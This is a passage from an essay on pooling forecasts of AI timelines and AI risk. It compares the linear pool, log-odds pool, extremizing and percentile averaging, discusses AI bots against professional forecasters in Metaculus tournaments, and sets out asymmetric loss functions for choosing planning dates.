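In this case, the forecasters to drop are those whose estimates duplicate others', and ranking the panel by accuracy wouldn't identify them. For AI forecasts, an analyst could find some of these duplicates before any question resolves by asking forecasters which model they used and whose estimates they read before making their own.

Searching for the group with the best past accuracy can mislead, because 20 forecasters form more than a million possible groups and some will look good by luck. When Elliott and Liao drew error patterns at random for eight equally skilled forecasters with 100 past outcomes, the plain average had the lowest mean squared error (1.41), followed by the search (1.45) and fully fitted weights (1.49). Wang and colleagues describe a method by Francis Diebold and Minchul Shin that combines selection with shrinkage.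 It first sets some weights to zero, then pulls the remaining weights toward equality.

### Ten bots against 274

A contest between AI systems and people shows how much selection can matter in an unscreened pool. Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments compare AI forecasting bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on questions that resolve within months. For an event that happens, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability to the professionals', so zero is a draw.

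Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the pooled forecast of the top ten bots scored −0.26 per question, while that of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Roughly, the top ten gave the true outcome a probability 0.3% lower than the professionals did, and all 274 together gave it a probability 11% lower. The gap between the top ten and the professionals could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.935).

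The result would mean little if the organizers had picked the ten bots that did best on the questions used for the comparison, because a few of 274 bots will do well by luck. In the spring 2026 contest, Metaculus avoided this by removing the 100 questions that the professionals also answered and ranking the bots on the other 227. If the summer contest followed the same rule, the ten were not chosen for their scores on the comparison questions. But both sets of questions covered the same months, so a bot suited to that season's events could have done well on both. Anyone pooling the bots in real time would also have had to choose them by their scores in an earlier season.

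In the spring contest, the best bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. Accuracy fell as teams grew beyond ten bots and leveled off at around 50. About 200 scored questions were enough to identify a strong group but not to rank the leaders, whose average scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9 on the tournament's main scale, with 95% confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide. Metaculus gave every bot in a team the same weight.

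Keeping only the best forecasters probably helps more with a pool of bots than with a panel such as LEAP, whose members were already chosen for their expertise or their record. Metaculus entered more than 60 of the 173 spring bots itself, all with the same basic prompt and some with older or weaker models, so the full pool contained both poor forecasters and near-copies.

### AI systems as members of the pool

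AI systems build up track records much faster than people do. The spring bots were ranked on 198 scored questions after about four months, and a quarterly economic survey would need decades to score that many. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's method to a pool of language models. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong but fragile when the pool included unreliable ones. Cooke's weights could identify the unreliable models, even with a fairly small set of seed questions.

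These records also go out of date quickly. Bot makers could change their systems during the Metaculus season, and a developer may replace the underlying model before a question about next year resolves.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported results from the institute's own benchmark. On that record, a pool might give the best AI systems as much weight as superforecasters. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, disputes what the result means. It argues that nobody has established whether the top systems forecast independently or mostly repackage market prices, and cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with those prices. A system that copies market prices can be very accurate but adds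 no information to a pool that already includes them.

### Whether the skill carries over to AI timelines

Forecasting tournaments leave little doubt that some people are consistently better than others at short-term questions. But nobody can test a forecaster on AGI directly, and Sarma and colleagues call extending track records to long-horizon questions an open problem. They recommend tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away to find out which kinds of forecaster predict progress best. The same problem appears in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda that defined long-term forecasts as those more than five years ahead. Forecasts of that length made when it was published began to resolve only in late 2025.

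Habits that improve accuracy on short-term questions may reduce it on long-term ones. In the spring tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no", and Metaculus prompted its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for a three-month forecast, but over thirty years it could lead a forecaster to expect a major technological change much later than it happens. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) likewise describes superforecasters as an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

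Some evidence suggests that forecasters who do well on ordinary questions may not do as well on AI progress. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, yet the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, which it did.

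Having predicted fast progress may be weak grounds for giving a forecaster most of the weight. The inverse formula gives a forecaster with typical errors of one year 94% of the weight when paired with one whose errors are four years. But AI benchmarks tend to rise together because the same spending and new methods drive them, so a long list of correct answers may reflect one correct guess about the period. If *n* questions all have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, they carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent questions, so fifty questions with a correlation of 0.2 are worth fewer than five independent ones. Cooke's calibration score has the same weakness, and *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for it.

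A forecaster who always predicts fast progress will seem skilled after a boom but not after a slump. Their record should still count, because they may have understood what caused the boom. A better test is whether they also predicted where progress would disappoint.

Some researchers have tried to avoid waiting for outcomes by scoring people on how well they predict one another's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the fifth of superforecasters who were best at this put the risk of human extinction by 2100 from all causes at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Weighting by this score would therefore greatly lower the pooled estimate of extinction risk.

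The score is a doubtful guide to accuracy, though. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone with a typical opinion will predict the group's answers well, whether or not the group is right. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) used a similar score in a survey about computers with subjective experience and found no significant link between the score and people's forecasts after correcting for multiple comparisons. That survey based the score on only two questions, so it could easily have missed a link.

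### How much weight partial evidence supports

Doubt about whether skill on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones is a reason to trust a track record less, but not to weight forecasters exactly equally. If there is any chance that the skill carries over, the better forecaster should get a little more than an equal share, and shrinkage can be used to calculate how much more.

Take the two forecasters whose best weights, on the questions in their record, are 0.857 and 0.143. Let *g* be the distance between the better forecaster's best weight and one half, which is 0.357, and let *s* be the standard error of the weight fitted to their record. Let *p* be the probability that their difference in skill carries over to AI timelines. If it doesn't, suppose that equal weights are best. Provided that the fitted weight is right on average for the recorded questions, and that a misplaced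 weight costs the same in both cases, the amount of shrinkage with the lowest expected squared error is:

*λ* = *p* × *g*² / (*g*² + *s*²)

Suppose *p* is 40% and the record is so short that *s* is as large as *g*. Then *λ* is 0.2, and the better forecaster's weight is about 0.57. If the better forecaster says 2035 and the other says 2055, the pooled date is about a year and a half earlier than the plain average of 2045. If the fitted weight came out exactly right, using it in full would move the date seven years earlier than the average.

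The benefit is small: compared with a plain average, these modest weights remove a fifth of the avoidable squared error, the part that perfect weights would eliminate. Using the fitted weight without shrinkage would quadruple the avoidable error. The choice of *λ* doesn't have to be precise, because any value between 0 and twice the best one (0.4 in this example) improves on equal weights in expectation.

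## Averaging probabilities, averaging odds or averaging dates

People who agree on how to weight each forecaster can still get different answers from the same forecasts, because there are several ways to average them. The two medians for extinction from AI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 3% and 0.38%, have a plain average of 1.69%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 1.07%, more than a third lower.

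The choice between averaging probabilities and averaging odds matters little for forecasts near the middle of the scale. For example, the mean of 30% and 80% is 55%, and the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 57%. The choice matters most near 0% and 100%, and many estimates of AI catastrophe are close to 0%. For dates, the methods often give similar medians but different chances of a very early or very late arrival.

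### The rules for a single probability

The *linear pool* is the average of the forecasters' probabilities:

*p* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

The *log-odds pool* averages the logarithms of the odds instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. They are zero at 50%, negative below it, and run to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. The rule is:

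*L* = [ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) + … + ln(*p*ₙ/(1 − *p*ₙ))] / *n*

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*L*))

Multiplying the odds and taking the *n*th root gives the same result, so many writers call this rule the geometric mean of odds. For the tournament's medians, the odds are 0.0309 and 0.0038. The square root of their product is 0.0109, or a probability of 1.07%.

*Extremizing* multiplies the pooled log-odds *L* by a factor *γ* greater than 1 before turning them back into a probability. With *γ* = 1.5, a pooled forecast of 70% becomes 78% and one of 30% becomes 22%. People extremize because several forecasters may each say 70% based on different evidence, and someone who knew all of it could be more confident than any of them.

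### The case for averaging log-odds

The researcher Jaime Sevilla recommends the log-odds pool as the default in *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* (2021), partly because the linear pool barely reflects differences between very small probabilities. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and an insider gives it 0.1%. The linear pool is 5.05% and the log-odds pool is 1.04%. If the insider says 0.01% instead, the linear pool falls only to 5.005%, while the log-odds pool falls to 0.33%. If the insider had good reasons for the lower number, the linear pool discards most of that information.

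Another argument for the log-odds pool is that, when forecasters agree on how strong a piece of new evidence is, it gives the same answer whether they update before or after pooling. Suppose the outsider and the insider both learn something that they agree is ten times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. The log-odds pool gives 9.5% in either order, while the linear pool gives 27% if they update first and 35% if they pool first.

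The log-odds pool has also done well in tests. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested pooling methods on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. An extremized log-odds pool was more accurate than several widely used alternatives. Even without extremizing, the log-odds pool beat both the average probability and the median.

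A contributor known as Simon M later compared the rules on about 850 resolved Metaculus questions. He used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. With equal weights for all forecasters, the log-odds pool scored 0.130, the median 0.134 and the linear pool 0.138. Giving more weight to recent forecasts lowered the log-odds pool's score to about 0.116, a larger improvement than switching from the linear pool to the log-odds pool. Sevilla likewise concludes that the weights matter much more than the averaging rule.

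These tests are good evidence for ordinary questions but weak evidence for tiny probabilities. Among 69 events that each had a 1% chance, fewer than one would happen on average, which is far too few to show whether 1% or 5% was the better forecast. The Metaculus data contained no forecasts below 1% or above 99%.

### The case for averaging probabilities

The philosopher Toby Ord replied to Sevilla with an example in which one option is worth 10 for certain and the other is worth 500 with some probability and otherwise nothing. Two experts put that probability at 10% and 0.1%. The gamble is worth 5.05% of 500, or about 25, under the linear pool, which makes it better than the certain 10. It is worth only about 5 under the log-odds pool, which makes it worse.

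Ord then lowered the second expert's estimate to one in a billion. The linear pool stays at 5%, but the log-odds pool falls to about 0.001%, so the gamble would be a bad choice even for a prize of 500,000. Ord found this absurd, since one of the two experts still thinks there is a 10% chance of winning. If this expert is as likely to be right as the other, the chance of winning is about 5%.

Ord also gave a case in which the linear pool does badly. Suppose the same two numbers are estimates of an institution's annual chance of failing, and what matters is how long it will last. One expert expects it to last ten years and the other a thousand, which average 505. The linear pool's annual risk of 5.05% implies an expected life of about 20 years, and the log-odds pool's 1.04% implies about 96. Ord suggested calculating the quantity of interest under each forecast and averaging the results. For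 the gamble, this gives the linear pool, because its value is proportional to the probability of winning.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* (2021) raises another objection to pooling log odds. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event a 50% chance and the other two 25% each. The log-odds pool gives each event 32.5%, for a total of about 97% instead of 100%. Rescaling fixes the total, but the probability of the first event then depends on whether the experts were also asked about the other two. The linear pool gives each event one third without rescaling. The same problem would arise if someone divided AI catastrophe into separate causes, pooled the log odds for each cause and added up the resulting probabilities.

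A commenter on the post gave a lottery as a counterexample. Nine people say that a ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and the tenth says 1 in 10. The linear pool is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. The log-odds pool is about 1 in 20 million, which is much more sensible. Another commenter replied with a case where the numbers are the same but the linear pool is more sensible. Ten people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine of them base their estimate on the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth says 1 in 10, having looked the sequence up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19.

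### When someone answers zero

A single forecast of exactly 0% makes the log-odds pool 0%, however many other people disagree, and a single forecast of 100% makes it 100%. If one person says 0% and another says 100%, the formula divides zero by zero and has no answer. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) point out in *Every pooling rule has its world* that software that returns 50% in this case is following a convention added to the rule.

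The table shows what happens when nine people say 10% and a tenth gives a much lower answer.

| Tenth answer | Linear pool | Log-odds pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1% | 8.0% | 10% |
| 0.0001% | 9.0% | 3.4% | 10% |
| 0% | 9.0% | 0% | 10% |

In a survey, an answer of zero often means "too small to bother with". Analysts can replace it with a small positive number before taking logarithms, but in this example the pooled forecast is 8.0% if they choose 1% and 3.4% if they choose one in a million. They can't tell from the survey which value to use. Sevilla suggests leaving out badly calibrated outliers, or using the median if that isn't possible.

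The linear pool has the reverse weakness, because it can never fall below the highest forecast divided by the number of forecasters. If one forecaster in ten is certain of doom, the pool is at least 10% even if the other nine say zero.

The estimates of p(doom) from LeCun (below 0.01%), Hinton (50%) and Yudkowsky (above 95%) show how far apart the linear and log-odds pools can be. If the two limits are treated as exact, the linear pool is 48% and the log-odds pool is 11%. But "below 0.01%" could mean a much smaller number. If LeCun meant 0.0001%, the linear pool would still be 48%, but the log-odds pool would fall to 2.6%. The log-odds pool therefore depends heavily on an exact figure that LeCun may never have considered.

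### Matching the rule to the forecasters

Tammet and colleagues argue that each rule is correct for some relationship between the sources. They built simulated worlds in which the true probability was known, then checked which rule recovered it.

Averaging probabilities is exactly right when each source describes a different possible case and only one case applies. For example, a question about "Cambridge" could refer to the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has a 30% chance of being true of one and an 80% chance of being true of the other, and both readings are equally likely, the overall chance is 55%.

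When the sources have independent evidence about the same case, multiplying their odds is the right method. Suppose one model classifies a picture, another classifies the accompanying text, and both start from a probability of 50%. If each then gives "yes" a probability of 80%, each has odds of 4 to 1, and the combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. For two forecasters, multiplying the odds is the same as extremizing with *γ* = 2.

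The log-odds pool is exactly right in a narrower set of cases. One is when two sources have independent evidence but each reports log-odds twice as large as its evidence justifies. Averaging halves the reported log-odds, which corrects the overconfidence, and adds them, which combines the evidence. The pool is also right when the sources repeat the same evidence, but they then give the same answer, so the linear pool works just as well.

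Tammet and colleagues measured the cost of choosing the wrong rule by simulating a bettor who divides a stake according to the pooled probability. The table, based on their results, shows the typical share of wealth lost after ten bets, compared with a bettor who uses the right rule.

| How the sources relate | Linear pool | Log-odds pool | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two cases applies | 0% | 1% | 45% |
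| Independent evidence | 46% | 38% | 0% |
| Log-odds twice too large | 10% | 0% | 56% |

On these numbers, the log-odds pool looks like the safest default, because it loses almost nothing where averaging probabilities is right. This does not hold for extreme forecasts. If every bet involved a pair like 10% and 0.1%, and each source was equally likely to be right, the same calculation gives a loss of about a third after ten bets.

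Multiplying odds also requires knowing where the forecasters started. Suppose two people with independent evidence both say 25%. If they started from 50%, both found evidence against the event, and the combined answer is 10%. If they started from 10%, both found evidence for it, and the answer is 50%. The general formula for two people who started from a probability *π* is:

combined odds = odds₁ × odds₂ × (1 − *π*)/*π*

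Ordinary extremizing assumes a starting point of 50%, which is risky for forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose two people start from a 1% chance of human extinction from AI, find independent reasons for concern and each arrive at 3%. Combining their evidence correctly gives about 8.7%. Extremizing with *γ* = 2 gives about 0.1%, which is lower than the 1% they started from, even though both found reasons to raise it.

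The evidence in AI forecasting is rarely independent, since most forecasters see the same benchmarks and read the same arguments. Tammet and colleagues tested a case in which two sources shared one observation and each had another of its own. The best extremizing factor was only 1.2, and no single factor removed all of the error. On the Metaculus questions, extremizing by 2.5 barely changed the Brier score and worsened the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

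Sometimes no rule that uses only the forecasters' probabilities can give the right answer. Ord described a game in which three players each get one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and whoever has the king wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each says that the third has a 50% chance of winning. Neither of them can have the king, so the third player is certain to win, even though any average of the two forecasts is 50%.

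For AI risk, the choice of pool therefore depends mainly on why the forecasters disagree. Sevilla himself recommends the linear pool for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, such as one forecast that assumes transformative AI will come from today's methods and another that assumes it will come from brain emulation. He prefers the log-odds pool for people who have already weighed all the arguments. The gap between LeCun's 0.01% and Yudkowsky's 95% seems closer to a conflict between models, because each knows the other's arguments and rejects them. That favors the linear pool for combining opposed camps, though the log-odds pool may still suit smaller differences within a camp.

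A simulation by a commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* provides one good reason to hesitate about the linear pool. The simulated experts all watched the same evidence build up but stopped watching at different times. The log-odds pool was more accurate because it gives extreme forecasts more influence, and the experts who had seen the most evidence tended to give the most extreme forecasts. If the most extreme forecasters of AI risk are also the best informed, the linear pool may give them too little influence. But there are extreme forecasters on both sides, so at least some of them are badly wrong.

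### The dispute over "Dissolving" AI Risk

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) put the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%. The essay divided the path to catastrophe into steps, collected people's probabilities for each step and combined them into a distribution of possible risk levels. The 1.6% was the geometric mean of odds across that distribution. Commenters pointed out that the ordinary mean of the same distribution was 9.7%, about six times as high.

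The difference mattered in the contest because the essay's headline figure was far below the relevant range of 7% to 35%, while the ordinary mean was inside it.

Bates argued that means are misleading when estimates span several orders of magnitude, and that the world is more likely than not to be one in which the risk is under 3%. The second claim can be true even if the overall probability of catastrophe is much higher. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the risk is 0.1% or 50%. The overall chance is then 25%, because half the time the risk is 50%. The log-odds pool gives 3%, so an insurer who relied on it would charge far too little.

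In Bates's defense, the distribution came from survey answers, which one might treat as several people's forecasts of the same risk. One commenter said this made the log-odds pool a reasonable default, and Bates agreed but accepted there was a fair argument for the ordinary mean. But the claim that we probably live in a low-risk world depends on reading the distribution as a range of possible worlds, and on that reading the probability of catastrophe is the ordinary mean.

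Another commenter thought the average was a smaller problem than the assumption that answers to different steps were independent. Suppose an optimist gives both steps of an argument 10% and a pessimist gives both 90%. Their probabilities for the whole argument are 1% and 81%, which average 41%. Combining their answers in every possible way adds imaginary people who are optimistic about one step and pessimistic about the other, and the average falls to 25%. The 9.7% may therefore be too low as well. Calculating each person's probability for the whole argument before pooling is safer.

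### Pooling distributions of dates

With dates, there is a choice between averaging the chances at each date and averaging the dates at each chance. Let *F*ᵢ(*t*) be forecaster *i*'s probability that AI arrives by date *t*, and let *Q*ᵢ(*u*) be the date by which that forecaster thinks the probability reaches *u*. The two methods are:

- linear pool: *F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*
- percentile averaging: *Q*(*u*) = [*Q*₁(*u*) + … + *Q*ₙ(*u*)] / *n*

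Statisticians also use the names "quantile averaging" and "Vincent averaging" for percentile averaging. On a graph with dates along the bottom and cumulative probability up the side, the linear pool averages the curves vertically, while percentile averaging does so horizontally.

Suppose two forecasters have normal (bell-shaped) distributions, one centered on 2035 and the other on 2055, each with a standard deviation of five years. Percentile averaging gives a normal distribution centered on 2045, also with a standard deviation of five years. The linear pool has two peaks, at 2035 and 2055, and a standard deviation of 11 years.

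| Percentile | Linear pool | Percentile averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 2029 | 2037 |
| 20th | 2034 | 2041 |
| 50th | 2045 | 2045 |
| 80th | 2056 | 2049 |
| 95th | 2061 | 2053 |

The methods agree on the median, but their 20th percentiles are seven years apart. This matters to a planner who uses the 20th percentile because a forecast that is too late would be harmful. The chance of arrival by 2035 is 25% under the linear pool and 2.3% under percentile averaging. Applying the log-odds pool to the chance of arrival by each date gives 0.6%.

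The linear pool and percentile averaging always have the same mean. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance of the linear pool as the average of the forecasters' own variances plus the variance of their means. In the example, that is 25 + 100 = 125. Percentile averaging never has a larger variance than the linear pool, and here its variance is only 25 because it removes the disagreement between the forecasters.

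Averaging percentiles can produce a forecast that none of the forecasters believes. In the example, each forecaster gives a 16% chance that AI arrives between 2040 and 2050, and so does the linear pool, but percentile averaging gives 68%.

The linear pool also has a drawback, because its median can jump after a small change in weights when forecasters are split. If the earlier forecaster's weight rises from 50% to 60%, the linear pool's median moves from 2045 to 2040, while the median under percentile averaging moves only to 2043.

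Percentile averaging can also fail when a forecaster thinks AGI may never arrive, much as the log-odds pool fails when a forecaster gives a probability of zero. A forecaster who sees only a 40% chance that AGI ever arrives has no median date to average. The linear pool can still use that forecast. If a second forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive eventually, averaging the two probabilities gives a 70% chance that it ever does, so the pool still has a median date.

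### Which disagreements favor which method

Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, recommend choosing a pooling method based on why the forecasts disagree. The linear pool is suitable if the forecasts describe different futures, any of which might happen, and percentile averaging is suitable if they are noisy estimates of one distribution, so that their differences are mostly error.

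They demonstrated this with a simulated epidemic. Four models disagreed about how fast the disease spread and, in one version, about whether immunity wears off. If immunity wore off, the disease could persist and infect people again, so total cases were more likely to be low or high than in between. Percentile averaging put one of its peaks in that less likely middle range. When the researchers scored whole distributions against simulated outcomes, the linear pool did better 84% of the time.

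Immunity hardly affected the size of the epidemic's peak, and for this forecast the models differed mainly in their estimates of the rate of spread. Percentile averaging did better in 54% of cases, and in 71% when the true rate was the average of the models' rates. The simulation gave both methods favorable conditions, since the true outcome always came from the same family of models as the forecasts.

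Howerton and colleagues warn that misusing the linear pool exaggerates the probability of extreme outcomes and may prompt unnecessary drastic action. Misusing percentile averaging understates that probability and can leave people unprepared.

Theory provides some support for percentile averaging. Krüger (2026) proves in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* that if individual forecasts have realistic levels of confidence, their linear pool is underconfident, and more so when the forecasters disagree more. Under mild conditions, percentile averaging is underconfident too, but less so. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Busetti in which percentile averaging also did better when the individual distributions had large biases.

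But if the individual forecasts are too narrow, the extra width of the linear pool can correct for that. Epidemic forecasts fit this explanation. According to Shandross and colleagues, the linear pool tends to give ranges that are too wide for short-term forecasts. For longer-term forecasts of COVID-19, where the models were more overconfident, a trimmed linear pool did best. AI timelines are much longer still, so this is modest evidence for the linear pool if AI forecasters are overconfident too.

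*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes averaging the curves at an angle between vertical, which averages probabilities, and horizontal, which averages percentiles. It treats the choice between the two as an empirical matter for each application. That is sensible for call centers, which get new data every day, but there are no data on past AGI arrivals with which to choose the angle.

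Some disagreement about AI timelines seems to come from slightly different readings of the same trend, as when two people who expect the same kind of progress choose 2033 and 2037. Some seems to come from expecting different futures, as when one person expects AI to automate its own development soon and another expects decades of bottlenecks. In the second case, the truth need not lie halfway between the two forecasts. It therefore makes sense to average percentiles among people who expect the same kind of progress, and to use the linear pool to combine forecasts across groups.

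Suppose three forecasters center their distributions on 2033, 2035 and 2037 and three others on 2053, 2055 and 2057, all with standard deviations of five years. Averaging percentiles within each camp reproduces the two curves in the earlier example, and the linear pool of those curves has its 20th percentile at about 2034. The 20th percentile is also about 2034 in a linear pool of all six forecasts, but it is 2041 if percentiles are averaged across all six. The method used within a camp hardly matters here, so an analyst can concentrate on whether the camps are describing different futures.

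This choice can be hard to see in published survey results. LEAP's dates for AGI, for example, are group medians. Taking the median expert's answer at each percentile is similar to averaging percentiles, so the resulting range mostly reflects how unsure a typical expert is and leaves out much of the disagreement between experts. Calculating the linear pool's early tail requires the individual answers.

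## The case for building unequal costs into the combined forecast

Squared error penalizes a date ten years too late as much as one ten years too early. Many economists object that people use forecasts to make decisions, so the best number to report depends on the costs of the errors. Elliott and Timmermann (2016), in *Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, describe a good forecast as one that produces low expected losses when people act on it. They want forecasters to consider the costs of different mistakes when choosing a model, estimating it and producing the forecast. They note that most empirical studies assume squared error without examining whether it suits the decision.

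*Essays on Economic Forecasting Under General Loss Functions* (Monostoriné Grolmusz, 2023) uses a standard example, sales forecasts, to show why forecast errors can have unequal costs. A company that overestimates sales pays to store unsold goods, while one that underestimates them runs out of stock, loses revenue and may damage its reputation. There is no particular reason for these costs to be equal.

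### What the mean and the median assume about costs

Choosing the mean or median forecast already assumes something about the cost of errors. The mean is the best date if the cost of an error grows with its square, and the median is best if the cost grows in proportion to the error. Both assume that early and late errors of the same size cost the same.

Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in 2030, 2035, 2040, 2050 or 2065. The median is 2040 and the mean is 2044. If each year of too-late error costs 3 units and each year of too-early error costs 1, the average costs are:

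| Date in the plan | Cost of being too late | Cost of being too early | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| 2035 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 2040 (median) | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| 2044 (mean) | 16.2 | 5.4 | 21.6 |

The best plan uses 2035. Even 2030, the earliest possible date, does better than the median or the mean. Acting on the mean costs two-thirds more than acting on 2035, though a forecaster who reports the mean to this planner may think of it as neutral.

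### The percentile rule

The best date has a simple formula when costs rise in proportion to the error. As before, each year the planned date is too late costs *a*, and each year it is too early costs *b*. Let *F*(*d*) be the probability that AI arrives by date *d*, and suppose we move the planned date from *d* to slightly later.

If AI arrives before *d*, the plan was already too late, and the move adds *a* for each year of delay. This has probability *F*(*d*). If AI arrives after *d*, the plan was too early, and the move saves *b* per year. This has probability 1 − *F*(*d*). Delaying the plan is worthwhile until the expected extra cost equals the expected saving:

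*a* × *F*(*d*) = *b* × (1 − *F*(*d*))

*F*(*d*) = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

The best date is therefore the percentile *b*/(*a* + *b*), which is the median when the costs are equal. If too-late errors are three times as costly as too-early ones, the best date is the 25th percentile. A ratio of 4 gives the 20th and a ratio of 9 gives the 10th. If too-early errors are three times as costly as too-late ones, it is the 75th.

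Statisticians call this loss function *lin-lin*, because it is linear on both sides, or *pinball* loss. *Bayesian Modal Regression for Forecast Combinations* (van Eijk and Ghosh, 2025) describes its connection with quantile regression, which predicts a chosen percentile, rather than the mean, directly from data.

Using the median does little harm when one error is only somewhat worse than the other, but a lot when it is ten times worse. If the distribution of dates is normal, using the median instead of the best date raises a planner's average cost by about 3% at a cost ratio of 1.5, 26% at a ratio of 3 and 144% at a ratio of 10.

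### Planning dates from the LEAP forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the LEAP panel provides the numbers for a rough example. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. At a cost ratio of 3, the planning date is the 25th percentile, so it moves from 2050 to 2039.

This leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100. The percentile rule can include it, because it matters only that the outcome falls after the planning date. An overall probability of 25% corresponds to 25/80, or about 31%, on the conditional distribution. Linear interpolation between 2039 and 2050 puts that percentile at roughly 2042.

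| Cost ratio | Percentile | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Including the 20% chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 2050 | 2057 |
| 2 | 33rd | 2043 | 2046 |
| 3 | 25th | 2039 | 2042 |
| 4 | 20th | before 2039 | 2039 |

These dates are only illustrative because they treat group medians as one person's distribution. A linear pool of the individual answers would probably be wider and give an earlier 25th percentile. For cost ratios above 4, the published figures don't cover enough of the early tail to give a date.

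The distribution's 25th percentile is 11 years before the median and its 75th is 15 years after, so it has a longer tail on the late side. A cost ratio of 3 therefore moves the conditional planning date 11 years earlier, while a ratio of 1/3 moves it 15 years later.

### Costs that grow faster than the error

Thirty years of unpreparedness might be far more than three times as harmful as ten. *Asymmetric quadratic* loss allows for this by setting the harm at *a* times the squared error when the plan is too late and *b* times when it is too early. The best date is where *a* times the average too-late error equals *b* times the average too-early error, with each average counting errors of the other kind as zero. Statisticians call this date an *expectile*. Unlike a percentile, it depends on how large the errors are as well as how often they occur.

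Another common choice is *linex* loss, which grows exponentially on one side and is roughly linear on the other. With the exponential side for too-late errors, it is:

loss = e^(*c*(*d* − *t*)) − *c*(*d* − *t*) − 1

Here *t* is the actual arrival date, and *c* controls how quickly the asymmetry grows with the size of the error. If *c* is 0.1 per year, a one-year error costs about the same in either direction. A ten-year error costs twice as much if the plan is too late as if it is too early, and a thirty-year error costs nearly eight times as much.

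If *t* has a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the average loss is e^(*c*(*d* − *μ*) + *c*²*σ*²/2) − *c*(*d* − *μ*) − 1. Its slope is zero when the exponent is zero, so the best date is:

*d* = *μ* − *cσ*²/2

The plan moves earlier by half of *c* times the variance, so doubling the standard deviation quadruples the shift. For proportional or squared costs, doubling it only doubles the shift:

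| Loss function | Shift with a standard deviation of 10 years | Shift with a standard deviation of 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional, cost ratio 3 | 6.7 years earlier | 13.5 years earlier |
| Squared, cost ratio 3 | 4.4 years earlier | 8.7 years earlier |
| Linex, *c* = 0.1 | 5 years earlier | 20 years earlier |

In *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, Christoffersen and Diebold (1994) studied this problem for general loss functions. They solved two leading cases exactly and developed numerical methods for harder ones. One of their examples was a random series with a constant expected value and partly predictable volatility. The best forecast under squared error is always that expected value, but under asymmetric loss it changes with the volatility. The 1997 revision of the paper emphasizes that the best amount of bias generally varies over time for this reason.

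A planning date for AI can change while the central forecast stays the same. If forecasters keep 2050 as their median but become less sure of it, a planner who fears being too late should prepare earlier. News that makes the future harder to predict would then be a reason to act sooner, even if it contains no evidence of faster progress.

The choice of pooling method also matters more when costs are unequal. The earlier example had two forecasters with distributions centered on 2035 and 2055, each with a standard deviation of five years. With *c* = 0.1, linex loss sets the plan 5.6 years before 2045 if the analyst uses a linear pool, but only 1.25 years before it if the analyst averages percentiles.

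The linex formula shouldn't be taken too literally for AI dates. For a normal distribution with a mean of 2050 and a standard deviation of 20 years, it can give a planning date of 2030. But this distribution puts a 12% chance on AGI arriving before 2027, and these impossible dates have a large effect on an exponential loss. A distribution that starts from today would give a planning date closer to the mean.

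### When costs change only the constant

So far, unequal costs have changed the date but not the weights on the forecasters. Elliott and Timmermann (2004), in *Optimal forecast combinations under general loss functions and forecast error distributions*, examined whether they should change the weights too. The combination has the form:

pooled date = constant + *w*₁ × date₁ + *w*₂ × date₂ + …

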